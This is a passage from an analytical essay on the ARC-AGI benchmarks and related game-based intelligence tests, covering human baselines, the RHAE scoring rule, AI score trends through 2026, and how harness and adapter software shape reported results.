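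Individual results varied widely around these averages. On the harder set, about a third of participants solved every task they tried and about a sixth solved none. For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one person found the solution, although only about ten people tried each task. LeGris and colleagues distinguish performance (how well a paid internet worker typically does) from competence (whether a human can solve the puzzle at all). Performance depends on pay, time pressure and who takes part. Many participants dropped out, so the true average on the harder set could be between about 56% and 69%.

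### What changed in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 had weaknesses besides its vulnerability to brute-force search. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that four contests used the same 100 private tasks, which risked leaking information about the tasks. Able people could also solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort, so the test could not distinguish good solvers from very good ones.

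The second version, released in March 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules more complicated. In one puzzle, the solver cuts out a framed area, resizes the coloured objects around it and fits each one into the hole with the same shape. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and the position of each depends on the one before. In a third, shapes stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline. In a fourth, every other shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

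The worked puzzle would be more like these if it had a coloured frame, with red meaning largest to smallest and blue meaning smallest to largest. A solver would then have to notice both the ordering and what controls it, usually from the same small number of examples.

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks, including many from the first version, and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: one public, one semi-private and one fully private. The designers removed tasks that programs had solved in the first contest, in 2020, and rejected new ones if a single program seemed likely to solve two of them. They also balanced the evaluation sets so that people's average scores differed by at most one percentage point.

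To find out which tasks people could solve, the foundation tested 407 members of the public in San Diego. It paid them $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Their occupation, technical experience and mathematical background had no clear relationship with their scores. Chollet and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks measure general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge. The result is good evidence that specialised knowledge doesn't play a large role, but it does little to show that the tasks measure general ability, because a test of eyesight might show the same pattern.

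The foundation's figures for how long people take are less consistent. *ARC-AGI-3* gives averages of about 30 seconds per task for the first version and 300 seconds for the second, but the 2025 paper on the second version gives 2.7 minutes, or 162 seconds. Online workers in the *H-ARC* study took more than four minutes per attempt on the easier ARC-AGI-1 tasks, though they spent much of that time colouring in the answer, and their longer pauses for thought totalled only about a minute. The second version seems to need more deliberate thought, but these measurements don't establish that it takes ten times as long.

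### What "solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, meaning that at least two people solved each task within two attempts each, not that anyone got a perfect score. On average, about nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). If a task had several test grids, solving one of them was enough to pass the initial screening. The foundation later used the same two-person minimum for ARC-AGI-3.

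Ten people could therefore meet this standard on ten tasks even if each of them solved only two. In practice they did much better than that, but well short of 100%. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test, it listed both kinds of score:

| Human score | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 2 humans" | 98% | 100% |
| Average | 64.2% | 60% |

Even these rows aren't directly comparable. The 98% matches the better score of the two original testers, rather than the share of tasks that at least two people solved. The 64.2% is the *H-ARC* average for three attempts, while AI systems get two. With two attempts it would be 60.2%, almost the same as the average for the supposedly much harder second version. The averages may be so close because the San Diego testers were more motivated or more able than the online workers.

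The average human score on ARC-AGI-2 also depends on which tasks it includes. The 2025 paper reports success rates of 66% for individual test grids and 75% for whole tasks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated*, argues that including easier training tasks raises the 75% figure. For the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to rank AI models, the post estimates from the paper's chart that about 4.8 people solved each task on average, or at most 53% of those who tried.

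The two-person rule also lets in some tasks that hardly anyone can solve. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of solving a certain task, and ten people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

So about a quarter of such tasks would pass the screening, and the foundation would correctly describe them as solvable by humans, even though most people would fail them.

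On the other hand, the average probably understates what people can do. Testers had 90 minutes and earned money for each task they solved, so they had a reason to skip the hard ones. Some tasks may also have more than one reasonable answer, which ARC Prize says is partly why it allows two attempts. Someone who picks the wrong interpretation both times may still have reasoned well.

Other tests that use the two-person measure have a similar gap. In *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles based on analogies, at least two people solved 96% of the tasks, but the average score was 69%. Whether a task counts as solvable can depend on who tries it. One task relied on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of the six participants who tried it knew.

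The two-person measure is the right way to show that a puzzle is fair, but it is a poor standard for a single AI system. It pools the successes of about ten people, who have up to twenty attempts between them, while the system gets two. A system that scored 70% on ARC-AGI-2 would be well below "human performance" by this measure, but above the average tester.

### The gap between the theory and the score

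The final score is the percentage of test grids that a system gets right. This corresponds to skill in Chollet's formula, which was meant to divide skill by priors and experience. The test's format limits priors and experience, but the score doesn't measure either.

Two programs with almost the same score can seem equally intelligent even if they relied on very different priors and experience. The winner of the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of operations that its programmer had written by hand, so it depended heavily on priors specific to grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiny neural network called CompressARC that also solved 20%, though on the public evaluation tasks. CompressARC starts each puzzle with random settings and learns only from that puzzle, so it has no earlier experience, although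 its designers built some useful structure into the network.

Since 2025, ARC Prize has reported the cost per task alongside the score, because intelligence involves finding a solution efficiently and brute-force search could solve any task with enough computing power. It reports a cost of $17 for human testers, mostly because of the attendance fee, and thinks $2–5 would be closer to the true minimum. Cost is a useful check on brute force, but it measures what a system uses while solving a puzzle, whereas Chollet's formula is about what the system needed to become able to solve it. The cost per task therefore excludes a human tester's childhood and schooling and most of a model's training.

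Extra training can make a system look more efficient. A model trained on a million similar puzzles may solve the test puzzles faster, score higher and cost less per task. By Chollet's definition, that training should count against the model.

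## What do interactive games add, and how are they scored?

An ARC-AGI-2 score doesn't show how quickly a system learned. In a game, the player has to use moves to find out how the game works, so testers can measure learning speed by counting moves. ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 around this idea and released it on March 25, 2026.

### What the games test

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games are meant to require:

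- Exploration: the player has to go and get information, because nobody supplies it.
- Modelling: the player has to turn what they see into an understanding of the game that predicts what each move will do.
- Goal-setting: the player has to guess what winning might look like and choose things worth aiming for.
- Planning and execution: the player has to find a series of moves that reaches the goal, and change it if something unexpected happens.

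The earlier puzzles mainly tested modelling.

The games are turn-based, so fast reflexes don't help. A game can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid. The designers barred numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

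Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that a player may pass by luck, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

### How a player learns a game

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that in the public game ls20, the player moves around a map and must bring a matching symbol to another object. A new player doesn't know this and sees only coloured shapes and a list of four available keys.

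From the first few key presses, the player might learn that the keys move one of the shapes, that the shape can't pass through certain colours, and that a bar on the screen gets shorter with every move. Then the shape crosses a small marking, and an icon on the far side of the screen changes. The player can step on the marking again to check that this wasn't a coincidence. An object elsewhere on the map has a symbol that resembles the icon, so the goal may be to make the two match and then go to the object. The level ends if this guess is right; otherwise, the player has used up a few moves but ruled out one possibility.

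*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how later levels add to these rules. The second level has items that refill the bar, which is the player's supply of moves. In the third, the player has to match the symbol's colour as well as its shape. In the last level of the preview version, the player can see only part of the map. A player's blog post, *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* (jyesawtellrickson), adds that the symbol must also be the right way round.

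A model can finish a level without understanding it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of the game ka59 in 37 moves while working from a false hypothesis that clicking teleported its character. It got stuck on the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them, because it kept clicking on the targets. This is a good reason to give later levels more weight in the score.

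### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize launched the test with the slogan "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure comes from 90-minute sessions in San Francisco, in which 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (A later ARC Prize article gives 458 participants.) According to the technical paper, ten people tried each game, but the candidates averaged only seven attempts each. ARC Prize applied its usual two-person minimum and sent games that fell short back to their designers.

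So the 100% is partly a result of how ARC Prize chose the games. The forum user momom2 calls the claim "basically p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. That seems too harsh on the selection itself, since the two-person rule is a reasonable way to screen games, but it is a fair complaint about the slogan, which compares the result of that screening with an AI system's average efficiency score. The Decoder pointed out at the launch that people and machines "aren't measured on the same scale".

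Individual people did much less well. In the records ARC Prize published of 342 plays of the 25 public games, the player finished every level in only 145 plays (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 12 who tried sp80 did. Even if everyone who tried sp80 had matched the baseline speed on every level they completed, their average score under the rules for AI would be just over a third, because most of them got stuck well before the end.

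In half of the unsuccessful attempts, people gave up in less than six minutes, although the testers didn't ask anyone to stop until 20 minutes had passed. As with ARC-AGI-2, the $5 bonus for each success gave people a reason to skip harder games. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, which probably made the human results look somewhat better.

### How the score works

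ARC Prize calls its scoring rule Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current version, which works like this:

1. For each level, rank the people who completed it by how few moves they took. The median person's number of moves is the human baseline. If there are two people in the middle, use the slower one.
2. Divide the human baseline by the number of moves the AI took, and square the result. This is the level score.
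3. If the level score is above 1.15, reduce it to 1.15. If the AI didn't finish the level, the score is 0.
4. Take a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 has a weight of 2, and so on.
5. Cap this average at the completed levels' share of the total weight. The result is the game score.
6. Average the scores of all the games.

For example, suppose that a game has five levels and an AI system completes the first three:

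| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 2.25 |

The game score is 2.25/15, or 15%. This is below the cap of 6/15, or 40%, for completing three levels, so the cap doesn't change the score. If the system had matched the human baseline on all three levels, it would have scored the full 40%. It therefore lost 60 percentage points for the unfinished levels and another 25 for slow play.

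Without the squaring, the same system would have scored 23%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks half credit is too generous for a system that takes twice as many moves as a person. That is a judgement about how much inefficiency should matter, and someone could reasonably prefer the 23%.

To save money, the foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. A completed level is therefore worth at least 4%, and a model that would have solved the level after the cutoff gets nothing for it. The people in the study had a time limit instead.

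momom2 argues that the scoring comes close to a simple yes-or-no measure of whether a system matches the best human. This goes too far, because the baseline is now a median player and a system that takes 50% more moves still gets 44% for the level. But the complaint that the test can't measure superhuman performance is mostly right. A system that needs half as many moves as the median player on every level gets 100%, just like one that only equals that player.

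### Changes to the baseline and the cap

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten people who tried a game. On April 14, 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median and raised the cap on level scores from 1 to 1.15 (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). One reason was that, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of moves impossible to reach, however well the player did afterwards. The old cap also kept people below 100% if they were slower than the baseline on just one level, even if they were much faster on all the others.

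ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by only half a percentage point. But AI scores were close to zero at the time, and the new baseline can raise a capable system's score much more. Suppose four people complete a level in 12, 16, 24 and 40 moves. The old baseline would be 16 moves, and the new one would be 24. A system that takes 24 moves would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

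The revised technical paper, dated April 20, gives two different maximums for the level score. Its formula caps the ratio of moves at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a score of up to 1.32, but its text gives a maximum of 115%, or 1.15. The scoring documentation and the list of software changes in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* both match the text, so the correct maximum is 1.15. A system reaches it by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline.

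The difference affects how much a system can make up for a slow level. If it gets the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take about 20% more moves than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. Under the paper's formula, it could take 68% more. In either case, a score of 100% doesn't quite mean, as ARC Prize says it does, that an AI system was at least as efficient as the median human on every level.

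A more serious weakness is that the later levels count the most but have the least human data. The last level of sp80 makes up 6/21 of that game's score, or 29%. Only two people completed it in the published records, so the rule would set the baseline by the slower of the two. They also did best at the game, so the "median human" on a late level may be much better than the median person who played.

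### Why count moves?

ARC Prize's summer 2025 contest, which used six preview games, shows why counting completed levels isn't enough. Rudakov's program kept a map of every screen it had reached and always went to the nearest move it hadn't tried. In later runs, Rudakov and colleagues found that it completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels without learning any rules.

In the contest itself, the program completed 12 levels in 278,158 moves and scored 3.64%, according to ARC Prize. An agent based on a language model completed only 5 levels but scored 8.04%, because it used far fewer moves (11,890). ARC Prize also made the full test harder to solve by luck. Apart from tutorials, it aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts. By comparison, random play has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level of ls20.

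The technical paper treats the number of moves as a single measure of several resources, including data, time, computation and risk. It works fairly well for data and risk, since each move reveals something and may lead to a loss. It works badly for computation, because a system can do any amount of computation between moves without lowering its score. For example, a system that has worked out a game's rules after 15 moves can write its own copy of the game and try a million plans in it before making its 16th move, much as Deep Blue searched for chess moves.

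ARC Prize has a reasonable defence. The system has to learn the rules before it can copy the game. Chollet's definition is about learning efficiently from experience, and the number of moves comes closer to measuring that than the cost per task does. The score doesn't count the plans that human players consider in their heads either. But it also leaves out any training before the game began, and it can make very expensive play look efficient. GPT-6 Astra's two official runs cost $19,000 and $26,000, according to ARC Prize, or about $350–470 for each of the 55 games.

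A system can also waste moves because it has trouble seeing the board. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several formats. When the model received the screen as rows of numbers, it used 200–300 moves and still failed. It needed 12–24 moves with a picture, and 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could write code. The human baseline was about 10. Banwait tried each format only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the large gap suggests that a low score can reflect the format of the game as well as the player's ability to learn.

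### Sampling the games that people invent

All 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 come from one studio and share the same grid and design rules. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose drawing from a much wider source, which they call the "Multiverse of Human Games" and define as every game that people could invent for other people to enjoy.

They argue that people design games as small versions of real challenges, and that play helps humans and other animals prepare for life. Some games exercise planning, others physical skills, and others the ability to work out what an opponent believes. Together, all the games that people could invent would then require nearly every human ability. If a system could learn any of these games as well as a typical person with the same amount of practice, it would have something like human general intelligence.

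Legg and Hutter's weights favour games with short programs, but nobody would want to play most of those games. Ying and colleagues instead give more weight to games that people are more likely to create and pass on. This avoids having to choose a reference machine, but it makes the measure depend on human tastes. The measure is therefore well suited to comparing machines with people, but poorly suited to defining intelligence for any possible mind.

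The AI GameStore is their first attempt to build such a test. They took about 7,500 games from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and another 500 from Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept popular, highly rated games and asked a language model which ones people could learn without much specialised knowledge, play within a few minutes and score with a number. This left 100 games. Another language model wrote a simplified version of each, and a person played it and asked for corrections until it worked, which took about half an hour per game.

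The researchers then recruited 106 people online to play ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven AI models from 2025 played all 100 games three times each. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, or 8.26% according to a table in the appendix, and the differences between the top six models were not statistically significant.

The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to complete failures. On 30–40% of the games the models scored less than 1% of the human median, and on most of the others they scored about 10–30%. Suppose a model scores 30% on 65 games and nothing on the other 35. The arithmetic mean would be about 20%. Ying and colleagues count every score below 1% as 1%, which gives a geometric mean of about 9%. Counting those scores as 0.1% would give about 4%. The models were clearly far behind people, but the exact size of the gap depends on the minimum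 score used.

### How well does the sample support the argument?

The argument is about all human games, but the 100 games are a small and unusual part of them. Each lasts two minutes and uses only a keyboard. Three of the researchers rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of seven abilities, including memory, planning and social reasoning. The average was 0.2 for memory and 0.5 for social reasoning. Seventy of the games mainly require one ability, which is timing and movement in 39 of them, social reasoning in one and memory in none.

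The search for short games that need little knowledge made this likely. It excluded poker, for example, and any game that takes weeks to master. Epoch AI uses a longer game, *Earthborne Rangers*, and the section it tests takes people 2–4 hours. Three AI models from 2026 played through it up to 30 times, with the rulebook and their own notes, and showed no sign of improving, which is a kind of failure that a two-minute game can't reveal.

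The AI GameStore also tests discovery less than ARC-AGI-3 does, because the models receive a description of each game before they start. Its games averaged 0.5 out of 5 for how much they require players to work out hidden rules.

Even the claim that people design games to prepare for life is doubtful for this sample. Companies put games on the App Store to make money, and a popular one may just be good at holding people's attention. The argument could still hold, since games made for profit can require many skills. But someone would have to examine the games to show that they cover human abilities, rather than assume it from the purpose of play.

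Another worry is that the interface is too slow. AI models can't react in real time, so the game pauses after every second while the model chooses its actions for each of the next five 0.2-second steps. In a game like Flappy Bird, where the player has to flap at the right moment to get through gaps, a model could crash before it sees the result of its first action. But when Ying and colleagues looked only at games that need little or no precise timing, the models did about as badly. They also describe a mistake that slow reactions can't explain. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another after the game had blocked the move.

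Better software did help, though. Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, scored 12.5% on the ten public games, compared with 5.9% for the older Opus 4.5 in the standard setup. The result doesn't show how much the model and the software each contributed, because both changed. It is also the newest result in the paper, which has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or other models from the second half of 2026. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in about six months, so the 8.5% is a poor guide to what current models could do.

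There is some evidence that the games measure a broader ability. Their ranking of the seven models had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of AI models. But seven models are too few to establish much, and a test that ranks models in the same order as existing tests adds little information about how they compare with each other. The games are more useful for comparing models with people, which the index doesn't do.

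### Games invented by machines

A test needs a steady supply of new games because developers can prepare for old ones. The cheapest source is a language model that invents them. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced gg-bench, a benchmark built this way. A language model wrote the rules of new two-player games and then the code to run them. Other programs learned each game by playing against themselves, then served as opponents for the models being tested. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7–9% of their games, while models trained to reason at length, such as o1, won 31–36%.

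The researchers can always produce more games, but the models get the rules in advance, so they don't have to discover how a game works. Ying and colleagues also worry that games made without human involvement may be unplayable or have little to do with anything people do. A win rate against trained programs also doesn't compare the model with people. Some of those programs may play badly and others better than any person, so even winning every game would not show that a model learns new games as well as people do.

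## How have AI systems scored, and how much is due to the software around the model?

AI systems took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, a little over a year on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. The table lists the main steps. Contest entries ran on fully private tasks and the companies' models ran on semi-private ones, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Where a model has two scores, the second comes from a run with a harness that preserves more of the model's earlier work.

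| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% |
| 2024 | The ARChitects, contest winner | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
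| March 2026 | Best model at launch | ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% / 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% / 100% |
| December 2026 | Tufa Labs, contest winner | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% |

### How the static puzzles fell

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations, which works only if the programmer has thought of the right ones. Language models did even worse at first. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

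The ARChitects, who won in 2024, used test-time training, which means the model keeps learning during the test. For each new puzzle, the system makes many versions by rotating, mirroring and recolouring it. It then adjusts the model's parameters on the example pairs from all these versions before answering, so it uses a slightly different model for each puzzle.

OpenAI's o3 instead wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered, which let it drop a rule that didn't fit an example and try another. It scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public training tasks, but Chollet said it could adapt to new tasks, which earlier GPT models could not.

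Contest scores dropped again on ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize (2025), NVARC won in 2025 with test-time training, many artificial practice puzzles, and parts of the Tiny Recursive Model. That model is a network with only 7 million parameters that revises a draft answer for up to 16 rounds. On its own, it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Software around the model already raised scores substantially on these static puzzles. The company Poetiq built a refinement loop, in which a model proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, and uses the errors to write a better one. The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31. ARC Prize expected companies to build general versions of such loops into their own systems, and considered the remaining gap in accuracy mostly an engineering problem.

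That forecast was largely right. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of verified scores, shows GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 92.5% in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5 reaching 90.4% two weeks later. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from training on similar puzzles.

### The first six months of ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 no model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%, while R&D World later put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. For the next models, ARC Prize's May 1 analysis reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

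GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in July was therefore a large improvement, and Opus 5 almost quadrupled it later that month. Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning. The model translated games into algebra and came up with equations for reflections. If a game has a mirror at column m, a piece at column x has its reflection at column 2m − x, and a player who knows this can plan a move without trying it first.

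GPT-6 Astra did something similar in September. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented shorthand for tracking the board. In the game ls20, for example, a player could replace a long description of the first few moves with the rule that stepping on the marking changes the icon.

The top scores overstate how well AI models do in general. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. ARC Prize lists scores from both harnesses in one column, so different software may explain part of the gap between these models and the leaders. But these two models' scores show that a system can be good at static puzzles and still very bad at learning games.

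### What each harness keeps

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. One uses a standard harness, a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's model and keeps only the model's own notes. The other uses a provider adapter, with features designed by the company that made the model. The adapter preserves hidden reasoning and summarises old parts of a long game (compaction).

Suppose that on its twelfth move in ls20, a model reasons that the shrinking bar shows how many moves it has left and that it should look for a refill. With the adapter, the model still has this reasoning on its thirteenth move. The standard harness doesn't keep the reasoning, so unless the model saved its conclusion in a note, it has to work it out again from the record of earlier moves.

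The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew beyond 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A model could then lose both the record of its early moves and its reasoning about them.

OpenAI published this account on July 29, five days after Opus 5 took the lead. It argued that a benchmark never measures a model in isolation, because someone always has to decide what the model can remember and how it receives the task. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both let them. On this view, the official harness tested GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions the model was never meant to work in.

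### Which scores tripled?

Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games with the two settings switched on. Its official leaderboard score of 7.8% is for different games, the semi-private ones. Readers who knew the official score could easily misread OpenAI's title, because 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | With both settings |
|---|---|---|
| Public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
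| Semi-private games | 7.8% | |

On the public games, the score roughly tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also used only a sixth as many output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every move.

The same mix-up affects a comparison with Anthropic's model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score is from the leaderboard. If the settings had also multiplied Sol's semi-private score by 2.9, that score would have been about 22%, below Opus 5's. This is only a rough guess, since nobody knows whether the settings help equally on both sets. It also doesn't account for what Opus 5 might have scored with better software of its own.

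OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games under the same rules. By that estimate, Sol with both settings was much closer to the average tester than its leaderboard score of 7.8% suggested.

### Which software is fair?

ARC Prize had kept custom software off its main leaderboard because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, rather than that of the people who wrote software for a particular task. In an extreme case, the custom software could contain the solution to every game, and a model could get a perfect score by copying the solutions out.

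Chollet replied to OpenAI that harnesses are not allowed if they were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He said general settings are acceptable if the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to everyone who uses its programming interface. The Decoder read this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but he accepted this as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

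This seems a sensible rule, although outsiders can't fully check whether a system follows it. ARC Prize describes the preserved reasoning as opaque, so observers can see that it helps but can't see what it contains. Developers may also have tried a feature on puzzle games while improving it, even if the feature is labelled general-purpose.

Results from a Duke University harness, which lets a model write and run Python code as it plays, show why ARC Prize was worried. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the public game tr87, but the model scored 0% with or without it on bp35, another public game. The Decoder describes tr87 as known and bp35 as unfamiliar, and concludes that hand-built strategies don't transfer to new games.

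Results from two games can't show how well a harness generalises. The Duke team designed its harness around three other public games, so the success on tr87 suggests that it did transfer to some extent. People also struggled with bp35, which only 2 of 14 finished. The tr87 result does show that Opus 4.6 could read a grid and enter its moves well enough to win, given suitable software. Its score of 0% on tr87 without the harness was therefore a poor guide to what it could do.

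Other software has produced even higher scores. Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, though that doesn't show how many moves it took. Strands Agents, which makes general software for building AI agents, reports a score of 99.95%. Its system keeps the history of the game in an external log and gives the model only the relevant parts. This is closer to general note-keeping than to a strategy for puzzle games, which suggests that good memory is most of what the standard harness lacks.

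### The 2026 contests

Contest entrants build their own software, but they can't use the companies' best models. Their systems run offline, and the winners publish their code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams entered the 2026 contests. The ARC Prize Foundation released the results on December 4, 2026.

Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the threshold for a Grand Prize that nobody had won since the contest began in 2024. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with a best score of 24.03% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also names Chen as the first winner of the prize. Chen's offline system was thus within a few points of the best commercial models, although those were tested on different tasks. Another entry, a 76-million-parameter model trained from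 scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, though the $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. The difference doesn't show that Tufa's system plays better, because contest entrants can design their own memory and tools, which Astra didn't have in that run.

Tufa had also won an interim prize in June with a system called The Duck (ARC Prize, 2026). The Duck ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on the contest's computers. The software turned the state of the game into Python variables, and the model wrote code to examine them, chose a move, looked at the result and then started again. The model could also view the board as a picture or as rows of characters. When the conversation grew too long, The Duck discarded the oldest messages, much as ARC Prize's official harness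 did.

Tufa found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse. Its gains came from better base models and from giving the model pictures as well as text. The third-placed team built a framework that could generate several possible moves and choose between them, but its best run had those features switched off. These are reports from a few teams rather than controlled experiments, but they count against the idea that puzzle-specific software accounted for most of the teams' performance.

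### How much does the harness add?

The strongest models score very differently with the standard harness and with the adapter. Faisal's article gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. It gives Claude Fable 5.2 81.2% with the standard harness, so the 97.72% in ARC Prize's list must be its score with the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
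|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |

With the adapter, all four models score within three points of each other, and GPT-6.2 Astra comes first. With the standard harness, their scores span more than 30 points, and Fable 5.2 comes first. The setup therefore affects which model looks most capable on ARC-AGI-3. Fable 5.2 may lead with the standard harness because it writes better notes for itself or because it depends less on its hidden reasoning, but the scores alone can't show which.

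ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

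More reasoning effort raised the score and almost halved the cost with the standard harness, because the model needed fewer moves, but it made little difference with the adapter. TNW points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. In the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both setups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

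The 96.7% result is surprising if the adapter helps mainly by preserving hidden reasoning, because a model with reasoning turned off should have little to preserve. The way the adapter handles the game's history may matter more. ARC Prize would have to test compaction and preserved reasoning separately to find out.

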